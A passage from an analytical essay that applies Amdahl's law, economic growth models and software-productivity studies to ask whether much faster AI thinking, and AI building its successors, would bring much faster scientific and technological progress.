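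On the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Uri Blass estimated that the best programs now gain almost nothing from running twice as fast. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but another contributor gave a good reason to expect it, which is that a program that already plays almost perfectly has few mistakes left to correct. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses noughts and crosses as the extreme case. Anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and after that, thinking faster can't improve their play. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take far more computing than anyone could ever do.

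A better method can improve performance as much as a large increase in speed. Another comment under Egan's interview notes that the chess program Rybka played about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware. At 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, Chessmaster would have needed to run about 45 times faster to catch up.

Human chess players seem to know that extra thought helps more in some positions than in others. For *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) used Stockfish 14 to analyse 12.5 million games from 2019, according to a summary on Lichess, where the games were played. As the title indicates, players tended to think longer when they had more to gain from it. A person with a million times longer to think would therefore spend most of that time on thoughts that had seemed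 least worth having.

A fast mind may also gain more from extra time than the chess program in the 2026 test did. The program's network was frozen, so it searched further without learning anything. At a million times human speed, a person who takes three minutes over a move would have almost six years of thinking time, and could spend those years studying chess.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

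Language models use extra time to write more reasoning before they answer. Whether this helps depends partly on how often they make mistakes and whether they notice them. Suppose each step is right 99.9% of the time and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the answer. Without corrections, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 steps succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts. A faster chip finishes the chain sooner but doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. A model that checks its work and fixes its mistakes can use the extra time much better.

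Many separate attempts can help too. If each has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 succeeds more than 99% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent and someone can recognise the right answer. Mathematics suits this approach because Lean can check every proof the attempts produce.

More attempts don't help if each has no chance of success. A dog that tries to prove a theorem a million times still won't prove it, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may be in the same position. But nobody can tell from a run of failures whether the chance was zero or just small.

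### Thinking without new information

Hutter considers a thinker that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It has longer to reflect on each thing it observes, so its decisions should improve. But it also receives less information for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to how much use it can make of that information. If its surroundings speed up equally, nothing changes from its own point of view.

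A doctor faces this limit when two diseases cause the same symptoms. If nothing in the patient's records favours one over the other, a million years of thought won't show which one the patient has, but a blood test might in an hour. Yudkowsky similarly contrasts mathematics, where progress depends almost entirely on how fast people think, with astronomy, where doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would help little because telescope time is scarce.

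It is harder to judge how soon a fast mind would reach the limit. Yudkowsky thinks humans make very poor use of the evidence they have already collected. If so, a fast mind could make many discoveries from existing data before it needed an experiment. AlphaFold 2 gives this view some support, since it learned to predict protein shapes from measurements biologists had already published. But biologists had spent decades making those measurements, and the network needed a new method to use them.

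Faster thinking helps most on problems where the necessary information is already available, a workable method exists and a wrong answer is easy to detect. Examples include proving theorems, writing software that has to pass a set of tests and searching for a good chess move. If the work doubles with each unit added to the size of a problem, finding a shortcut usually helps more than building a faster machine. When two explanations fit all the existing evidence equally well, choosing between them requires another measurement.

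## Experiments, materials and people that do not speed up

Thinking faster shortens only the thinking in research. Measurements take just as long, and most research also involves waiting for cells to grow, equipment to arrive or a committee to meet. This is an objection to step 4 of the speed-up argument, which holds that faster thought brings faster progress.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share, so the rest of the job limits the gain. Research has a similar limit, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting. Suppose researchers spend a tenth of a year-long project, 36.5 days, waiting and the rest thinking. If they start thinking a million times faster, their 328 days of thought shrink to 28 seconds, but they still wait 36.5 days, so the project takes about a tenth as long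 as before.

To put this in general terms, let *w* be the share of the original time that is waiting and *s* the speed-up of thought. If the whole project originally took one unit of time, the waiting still takes *w* and the thinking now takes (1 − *w*)/*s*. The total gain *S* is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

However large *s* becomes, the new time can't fall below *w*, so the total gain can't exceed 1/*w*.

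| Waiting in a year-long project | Gain if thought is 100 times faster | 10,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (half a year) | 1.98 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 |
| 10% (36.5 days) | 9.2 | Just under 10 | Just under 10 |
| 1% (3.7 days) | 50 | 99 | Just under 100 |
| 0.1% (8.8 hours) | 91 | 909 | 999 |
| 0.0001% (32 seconds) | 100 | 9,900 | 500,000 |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project about nine times faster, and thinking a million times faster raises that only to just under ten. For a millionfold speed-up in thought to make a year-long project even 500,000 times faster, the project can include only about 32 seconds of waiting.

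The law applies to a fixed project, with the same experiments in the same order. A mind running a million times faster than a person would experience the 36.5 days of waiting as 100,000 years. It could spend that time on other problems, which wouldn't bring the result any sooner, or on redesigning the project to need less waiting. Most of the dispute is about how much waiting such a redesign could remove.

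### Cells at their own pace

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, has argued since 2008 that the need for experiments rules out instant progress. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he writes that no amount of thinking will reveal how cells age or how people lose their telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of chromosomes. Experiments on living things give contradictory results, which call for more experiments. Each experiment takes days, months or years, because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

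Kelly doesn't think simulation avoids the delay. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and somebody has to wait for results from the real thing to find out whether the omission matters. He adds that a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body does.

That is probably true, but few scientists need to model every molecule. Once they have tested a model, they can also use it many times without waiting again. Astronomers checked their model of the solar system against centuries of observations. They can now calculate an eclipse a hundred years away almost at once, using little more than the masses, sizes and movements of the Sun, Earth and Moon. It isn't clear how much detail biologists could leave out of a model of a cell. Kelly accepts that simulations can pick out the most promising ideas and that AI will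 make discovery significantly faster. His argument counts against AI curing ageing in an afternoon, but it is compatible with AI finding a cure in a tenth of the usual time.

### One experiment after another

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that running many experiments at once only partly reduces the delay, because scientists often need one discovery before they can look for the next. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, takes drug development as an example. Chemists need days or weeks to make a candidate molecule, toxicity tests take weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. There may be about 10³³ drug-like molecules, so nobody can try them all.

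Luuk tested the argument with a computer simulation in which an agent searches for useful hypotheses among many useless ones. The agent can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. A test takes one unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one, regardless of β.

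If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses is useful, an agent picks a useful one with probability:

β + (1 − β)r

When useful hypotheses are very rare, this is close to β. An agent with a β of 0.9 can therefore be at most about nine times faster than one with a β of 0.1, however hard the problem is. In the physical setting, the cleverer agent was 8.9 times faster. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time there, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

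Only tests take time in this simulation. Every agent, even the most foolish, thinks infinitely fast, so the ninefold advantage comes entirely from choosing better. Faster thinking can't save any more time, and the perfect chooser still has to wait for about nine tests.

But Luuk built that delay into the model. Its agents can't shorten a test, run two at once or learn anything by re-examining old results, so we can't learn from the simulation whether a real machine could do these things. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and isn't an empirical model of existing AI systems. He also accepts that trial and error can be very fast when the experiments are purely digital.

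### How much waiting a clever experimenter could avoid

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answered an earlier version of the objection in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). The futurist Anders Sandberg had asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself, and had suggested seven factors: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light.

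Loosemore and Goertzel thought none of these limits would prevent a rise to 100 or 1,000 times the human level. Once a human-level machine existed, governments and companies would find the money to develop it. If its software proved too complicated to improve, the machine could move to faster hardware. A shortage of hardware would slow only the early stages. They expected bandwidth and the speed of light to matter little at first, because nerve signals are so slow that a machine could run a thousand times faster before either became a serious limit.

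They were less certain about experiments. They accepted that some may be impossible to hurry, just as nine women can't produce a baby in a month. Others may be slow only because nobody has thought of a quicker way. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, for instance, a clever machine might get the same information from very small, fast experiments.

Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that experiments could probably run faster than they do now. Research today is short of good scientists, and companies complain about the cost of staff, not about how slowly experiments run. If experiments were also running as fast as physics allows, research would have hit two unrelated limits at the same time, which Loosemore and Goertzel find implausible. They argue that more scientists would surely discover faster ways to experiment.

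This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much. A laboratory that spends 90% of its time thinking and 10% waiting is short of thinkers, and its managers will complain about staff. But even infinitely fast thinkers would make it only ten times faster, unless they also found ways to cut the waiting. For a thousandfold gain, the waiting in a year's work would have to be cut to less than nine hours. Loosemore and Goertzel forecast a thousand years of science in one year only if the speed of experiments doesn't become a significant factor. They thought no analysis at that stage could reach a sensible conclusion about a millionfold increase in intelligence.

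*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get results sooner: run experiments faster, make them more efficient, run many together and choose the most useful ones first. One existing machine tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The essay suggests that a better experimenter might learn from ten experiments what a worse one learns from a thousand. Some inventions were also delayed by a lack of thought rather than a lack of materials. The essay's example is the hot-air balloon. Ancient civilisations had everything they needed to make one, but apparently nobody thought of it until the eighteenth century.

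If such methods cut the waiting by a factor *e*, Amdahl's law becomes:

S = 1 / (w/e + (1 − w)/s)

If a project is 10% waiting and the waiting doesn't shrink, the project can speed up at most 10-fold. If better choices let the researchers do a tenth as many experiments, and better equipment makes each one ten times faster, then *e* is 100 and the ceiling rises to 1,000. For a speed-up of half a million, they would have to cut the waiting about 100,000-fold.

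Smaller equipment can make an experiment faster, but the gain in speed may be much smaller than the reduction in size. *Think Twice* proposes dropping a tiny grain of diamond inside a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A weight takes about 3.4 seconds to fall 56 metres, and a grain takes about 14 milliseconds to fall one millimetre. The distance is 56,000 times shorter, but the fall is only about 240 times quicker because falling time depends on the square root of the distance. To a mind running a million times faster than a person, 14 milliseconds would still feel like about four hours.

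Running experiments at the same time can shorten even a sequence in which each result determines what to try next, but it requires many more experiments. If the sequence has ten yes-or-no experiments, researchers could set up every experiment they might need and run all 1,023 at once, which would take only as long as a single experiment. For a sequence of twenty, they would need more than a million. This doesn't work if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new material or a grown animal. It also doesn't help when the question is what happens over a long period, for example whether a treatment is still safe after twenty years.

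The best historical evidence in *Think Twice* is the Second World War, which brought radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within about six years. The essay guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than in a similar period before the war, and calls the figure subjective. The war also brought far more money and equipment, so more thinking can't explain all of the speed-up.

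### Hands, signals and committees

Acceleration limits how fast equipment can move. Suppose a robot arm moves a tool half a metre in one second, speeding up for the first half of the distance and slowing down for the second. Moving it *k* times faster takes *k*² times the acceleration. At 1,000 times the speed, the tool would undergo about 200,000 times the acceleration of gravity and reach a kilometre per second halfway through the movement. At a million times the speed, it would have to reach 1,000 kilometres per second, and no known material could survive the acceleration.

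Yudkowsky expected a fast mind to respond to slow arms by building better ones, and small arms can move quickly because they have less distance to cover. But someone has to build the first ones with existing equipment. Larger projects take even longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that high-tech factories and power stations usually take one to three years to build, and that even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built unusually quickly, took ten months.

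Communication also takes time. Light needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a person. Such a mind could control equipment in the same building fairly closely, but if it sent an instruction to the other side of the world, it would wait a day and a half of its own time for a reply.

People and institutions also keep their own schedules. The same paper gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. A 15-day wait in a year-long project limits the total speed-up to less than 25-fold, however fast the other work goes. The agency's meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine was almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Officials could change such rules in an emergency, but the rules exist partly to give people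 time to read the evidence and object.

Luuk also simulated approval delays. Without them, the agent with a β of 0.9 finished 8.6 times sooner in the digital setting than the agent with a β of 0.1. When some of the most important steps needed slow authorisation, it finished 2.8 times sooner. The approvals took up a larger share of the cleverer agent's total time because it wasted little time on useless tests.

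Speeding up technology without speeding up people can also make decisions worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical history that runs ten times faster, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The paper compares a tenfold speed-up in technological change to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People might respond by handing more decisions to machines, which would reduce the delay but also give up some human control.

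### A century of progress in a decade

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make one of the more careful estimates of how much progress would speed up. They ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into ten years, and whether AI could supply it. They measure effort by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, so the measure combines the machines' speed, number and ability.

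Ten times the effort wouldn't be enough, for two reasons. Researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, and new ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the rate of progress rises with effort to the power of 0.75. To make progress ten times faster at the start, effort therefore has to rise by:

10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5 times

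Research effort currently grows by about 4% a year, which is roughly enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If progress goes ten times faster, ideas get harder ten times faster too, so effort has to grow by 40% a year. Over ten years that multiplies it by about 29:

21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times

MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then raise it tenfold to 10,000 to allow for physical experiments and equipment. They base this on a model in which thinking accounts for 70% of research, and physical labour and equipment account for the other 30%. If the physical part stays constant, the initial jump has to be 3.73 times larger and the yearly growth 43% faster. By my arithmetic, this comes to about 7,400 times in total, which is within their 10,000.

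In the paper's conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer increase the computing power they use for training, and AI doesn't set off a cycle of ever faster software improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold increase its argument requires. One passage of the paper gives ten billion, but the yearly rate and the table both give ten million. In the aggressive scenario, research effort grows 100-trillion-fold.

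These apparently overwhelming margins depend on how the model treats physical work. The model assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments and equipment, though with diminishing returns. A laboratory with a fixed number of microscopes could then progress at any speed, given enough thinking. Under Amdahl's law, however, a fixed amount of waiting limits the overall speed-up, however much thinking is done.

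In a footnote to the paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less generous model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. Researchers first do the tasks they can do in parallel, until nearly all the remaining work depends on experiments that must be run in sequence. Ten million times more effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that under this model the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear".

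The main text gives several reasons to expect it anyway. Progress is an average across many fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow ones in medicine or particle physics. Researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest. Society would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories and, later, robots to staff them.

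The point about averages does more to support the estimate of total progress than to show that patients would benefit, because a century's worth of progress could arrive in a decade while most diseases remain incurable. The other points are plausible. They describe ways to need fewer experiments or to run more of them at the same time, so they are arguments that *w* is smaller than it looks.

If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a century of progress could happen in a decade, that is a tenfold speed-up, and it would take a ten-thousandfold increase in research effort. They calculate that their conservative scenario would bring more than three hundred years of progress in a decade, about a thirtyfold speed-up, if physical limits didn't matter. They say even faster progress is possible, but their estimate doesn't support a millionfold acceleration.

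### What happens in software

Software should be the easiest place to turn faster thinking into faster progress. Programmers don't have to wait for cells to grow or concrete to set, and a computer can test a program in seconds or minutes. AI tools are already very good at writing code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that gave its staff AI coding tools with no spending limit. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to double their output within a year. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that colleagues have checked and added to the product. The company did not reach the target until the tenth month.

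Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept rising as they gained experience. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The gains were concentrated in newer projects and very small in old ones. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and automated review soon covered more of them than human review did. Human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that the company later undid or fixed stayed flat, so the lighter checking hadn't caused obvious damage by the end of the study.

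The company didn't assign AI tools at random, and He and colleagues are unsure of the exact size of the effect. They chose an unusually favourable company, so they treat the result as an upper bound rather than a typical gain. The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of progress, especially once managers have made it a target.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The effects shrank at each stage between writing code and releasing a product:

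| What they counted | Output with all three generations of AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8-fold rise in commits is the 180% increase in coding activity that news reports often quote, but releases rose by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, releases would rise by this much if about three quarters of the work of making a release had not sped up. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 32%. This is a rough illustration, because AI tools may also write more lines than a job needs.

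Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people still have to review, combine and release what AI produces. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can replace the other. At zero they can't replace each other at all, and at one, the value in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of thinking and equipment, they can do so quite readily. At 0.25, if the two count equally at the start, unlimited AI output raises the combined result by only 26%. The estimate applies to a particular kind of software work and needn't hold for laboratories, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the elasticity it assumes.

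Neither study shows how fast fully automated software development would be. In both, people remained in the process and caused most of the delay, rather than physical limits. A company whose machines decided what to build, checked each other's work and released it would no longer have to wait for human reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved part of its review to machines. The port of Bun in 11 days suggests how fast the work can go when tests can do most of the checking and, as in any port, nobody has to decide what the program should do.

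Automating the reviewers would leave other delays, such as long test runs and, in AI research, the wait for scarce computing power. Customers would not speed up either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of four large online marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. They can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether people hadn't found them yet.

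## When faster minds build faster minds

An AI company can use its systems to help build their successors. If the current systems speed up the research, the next generation arrives sooner and speeds up the work on the one after that. This feedback loop, the second half of step 4, might turn a modest speed-up into an enormous one.

### Every doubling in four years

Yudkowsky described the loop in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005) quotes its opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. They start from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. People do the work behind each doubling, so each one takes two years of human work. If machines take over that work, each doubling takes two *subjective* years, which take less calendar time each time the machines get faster.

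Suppose the machines start at human speed. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The sum never passes four years, however many terms you add, so in this model the machines become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. The first doubling takes two years. The twentieth, which brings the machines to about a million times human speed, takes two minutes, and all the later doublings together take another two minutes.

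The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published the same argument in 1985, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the machines don't need to double in speed each time to become infinitely fast in a finite time. Suppose each generation takes two subjective years to design, and the *n*th generation is *n*² times faster than the first. The total design time is then 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times faster, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the machines never become infinitely fast. They would still reach a million times their original speed in about 29 years.

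Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without setting off anything like this. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guesses that if Intel's engineers had much older computers, each doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18, and with much newer ones, perhaps 17. As far as he knew, the speed of their computers wasn't what limited the engineers. The feedback in his 1996 essay is much stronger, because the engineers themselves run on the chips they design.

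### Speed, numbers and intelligence

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers called this a *speed explosion*, to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. Either could happen without the other. For example, the machines at the end of Yudkowsky's four years might be faster but no more intelligent than those at the beginning.

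The machines experience a speed explosion differently, because every doubling takes two years of their own time. By the time they reach a million times human speed, they have worked for 40 years. They never reach the singularity, because infinitely many doublings would take them infinitely many years. Hutter pointed out that the members of a society that speeds up as a whole may not notice any acceleration.

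The faster minds would notice anything that had not sped up with them. During the twentieth doubling of their speed, a three-month wait for new chips would last 130,000 years of their own time.

Most recent models of the feedback loop define the quality of AI software by its efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. Doubling the efficiency doubles the labour. An operator can then run more copies or, up to a point, run the same number faster. These models describe what Ord calls a labour explosion, which is neither of Chalmers's explosions. Ord thinks it gives a rough lower bound on what could happen, since machines could also use some of their effort to become more intelligent.

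Modelling intelligence itself is harder because nobody agrees on how to measure it. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that computer chess ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. This seems to suggest that huge increases in input bring only steady improvement.

Ord replies that the line is straight because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every ten years improves steadily in rating while its odds of winning grow exponentially. A logarithmic scale can't hide a singularity, though, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm.

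Other measures can become infinite without much changing. A system that stops making mistakes on some set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, even if it can't do anything else.

### When each doubling takes more work

The four-year series assumes that the tenth doubling is no harder than the first. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, so later ones usually take more work. Suppose each doubling takes *f* times as much work as the one before. Since the machines are also twice as fast each time:

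time for the *n*th doubling = 2 years × (*f*/2)^(*n* − 1)

| *f* | Second doubling takes | Twentieth doubling takes | Time to a millionfold speed-up | Infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 2 minutes | 4 years | After 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 3 days | 8 years | After 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.9 years | 9 months | 26 years | After 40 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 40 years | Never |
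| 2.2 | 2.2 years | 12 years | 115 years | Never |
| 3 | 3 years | 4,400 years | 13,300 years | Never |

If *f* is below two, the machines speed up faster than the work gets harder, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If *f* is exactly two, every doubling takes the same time, and if it is above two, each takes longer than the last. Near two, small differences in *f* matter a great deal. Raising it from 1.9 to 2.2 increases the total time from 26 years to 115, and nobody can measure the difficulty of research precisely enough to tell those two values apart.

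The forum post *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) reaches the same threshold. It supposes that all possible software improvements are sorted into tiers, each of which doubles the software's quality. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the doubling time stays the same.

The post also shows how much the speed-up argument depends on the length of the first doubling. In its example, a machine matches all the world's AI researchers together in 2080, after 80 years of research. Over the next year the machine adds one year's worth of progress, improving its software by about 1.3%. At that rate the software takes about 58 years to double in quality, and twenty doublings take more than a thousand years.

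However, this calculation treats every year of past research as adding equally to the total. Recent estimates of the pace of software progress in AI are far higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, counting only software improvements. If that pace held, twenty doublings would take seven and a half years.

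There may also be a limit to how many times software can double in efficiency. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* argues that for any task and any computer there is a best possible program, so a program 25% as efficient as the best can double its efficiency only twice. This is true of a fixed task, but it is less clear how it applies to intelligence in general, because a better mind may take on different tasks.

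Naam's argument from chemistry raises a similar problem, since the improvements in his example together never amount to more than a doubling. Machines that finished every round in a second would reach that limit sooner but not exceed it.

### A fixed wait in every round

Suppose each round also requires 0.1 years (36.5 days) of waiting for something that doesn't speed up, such as the manufacture of a chip. With *f* equal to one, the thinking for twenty doublings still takes four years and the waiting adds two, so a millionfold speed-up takes six years.

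From the sixth round onwards, the machines spend more time waiting than thinking. In the twentieth, they think for two minutes and wait for 36.5 days. They can never complete more than ten rounds in a year, so they can't become infinitely fast in a finite time. But ten doublings a year would still make them about a thousand times faster every year, so if the wait is this short, it makes little practical difference that there is no singularity.

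Ord proves a general version of this. He calls the time one trip around the loop takes the *generation time*. If it can't fall below some minimum, the machines complete only a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to their ability, however large, so their ability is still finite at that date.

A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and improvements that add up without limit. Ord shows that if the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies ability by an astronomical factor. But if it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, there is a singularity even if the *n*th generation adds just 1/*n* to the machines' ability. These slightly shorter times add up to about 100 years, so a singularity needn't come soon.

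Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short, since an AI can rewrite its *scaffold*, the surrounding program that gives it instructions and tools, in seconds. But a better scaffold improves only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the way companies train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

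Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly go through several phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially. As machines take over, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. Finally, the machines approach some upper limit and progress levels off. He adds that AI research could become dangerously fast without any of this. If automation made it ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

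### How quickly AI research gets harder

Economists have tried to estimate how fast ideas run out in AI research, which is roughly what *f* describes. The standard model gives the rate of progress in software quality, *A*, as:

rate of progress = constant × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

*L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If machines do all the research, doubling *A* also doubles *L*, because the same chips can do twice as much thinking. Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning the ratio *r* = λ/β is above one.

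Chan and colleagues use this model to ask how quickly AI research might accelerate once machines do all of it. The paper's more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who examined the history of three areas of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

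On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. That is almost the same as the series above with *f* equal to 1.5, except that the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead of two years. After nine doublings the pace is more than ten times what it was at the start:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

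At that point a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. In the same model, software quality would become infinite less than two months later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down in this way and that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year.

The evidence for *r* is also weak. In two of the three research areas, the 90% uncertainty range includes values below one, at which progress would slow down. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work contributed. Computing power was also growing rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips.

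The value of λ is also surprisingly high, since economists usually assume it is no higher than one, to allow for duplicated work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster. If λ is one, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17 when the ratio *r* stays the same, but there is no acceleration at all when β stays at 1.01.

Other omissions could mean that the true value of *r* is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. A brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case a gain in ability would be worth more than these estimates reflect.

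### Waiting for chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Suppose a company sets aside 10,000 chips for research, and a useful experiment occupies 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run ten experiments at a time, or about 520 a year. If its researchers start thinking a hundred times faster, it can still run only about 520 a year.

Faster researchers could learn more from those experiments by planning each one more carefully, stopping it as soon as it was clearly failing, or finding a smaller test that answered the same question. If they learned five times as much from each experiment, research would go five times faster, which is still far less than their hundredfold advantage.

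Adding researchers is limited by the same shortage. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. If the AI were as good as an expert and needed no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million while keeping the same chips for experiments would have one ten-thousandth as much computing power for each researcher's experiments.

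The hardware loop in Yudkowsky's essay partly avoids this, because faster chips shorten the experiments as well as the thinking. But a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture, so most current forecasts concentrate on software, which a company can improve and then redeploy almost immediately on the chips it already has.

#### Can thinking replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. This is the elasticity of substitution, the quantity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers and AI tools. If it is above one, enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips, but if it is below one, the number of chips caps useful research effort, however much thinking is available.

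When the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below one, a software explosion could happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find, by enough that a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company can easily replace people with chips, it should respond by using much more computing power per employee. In the simpler version of their analysis, the companies did so, with an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that each 1% fall in the relative price of computing went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee.

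The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers may need to test them on models nearly as large as the best current ones, which keep growing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models need a hundred times more of it, a full-sized experiment costs ten times more. Measured this way, the elasticity was −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

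The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for experiments and full-sized models by the same proportion, so it doesn't settle which conclusion is right.

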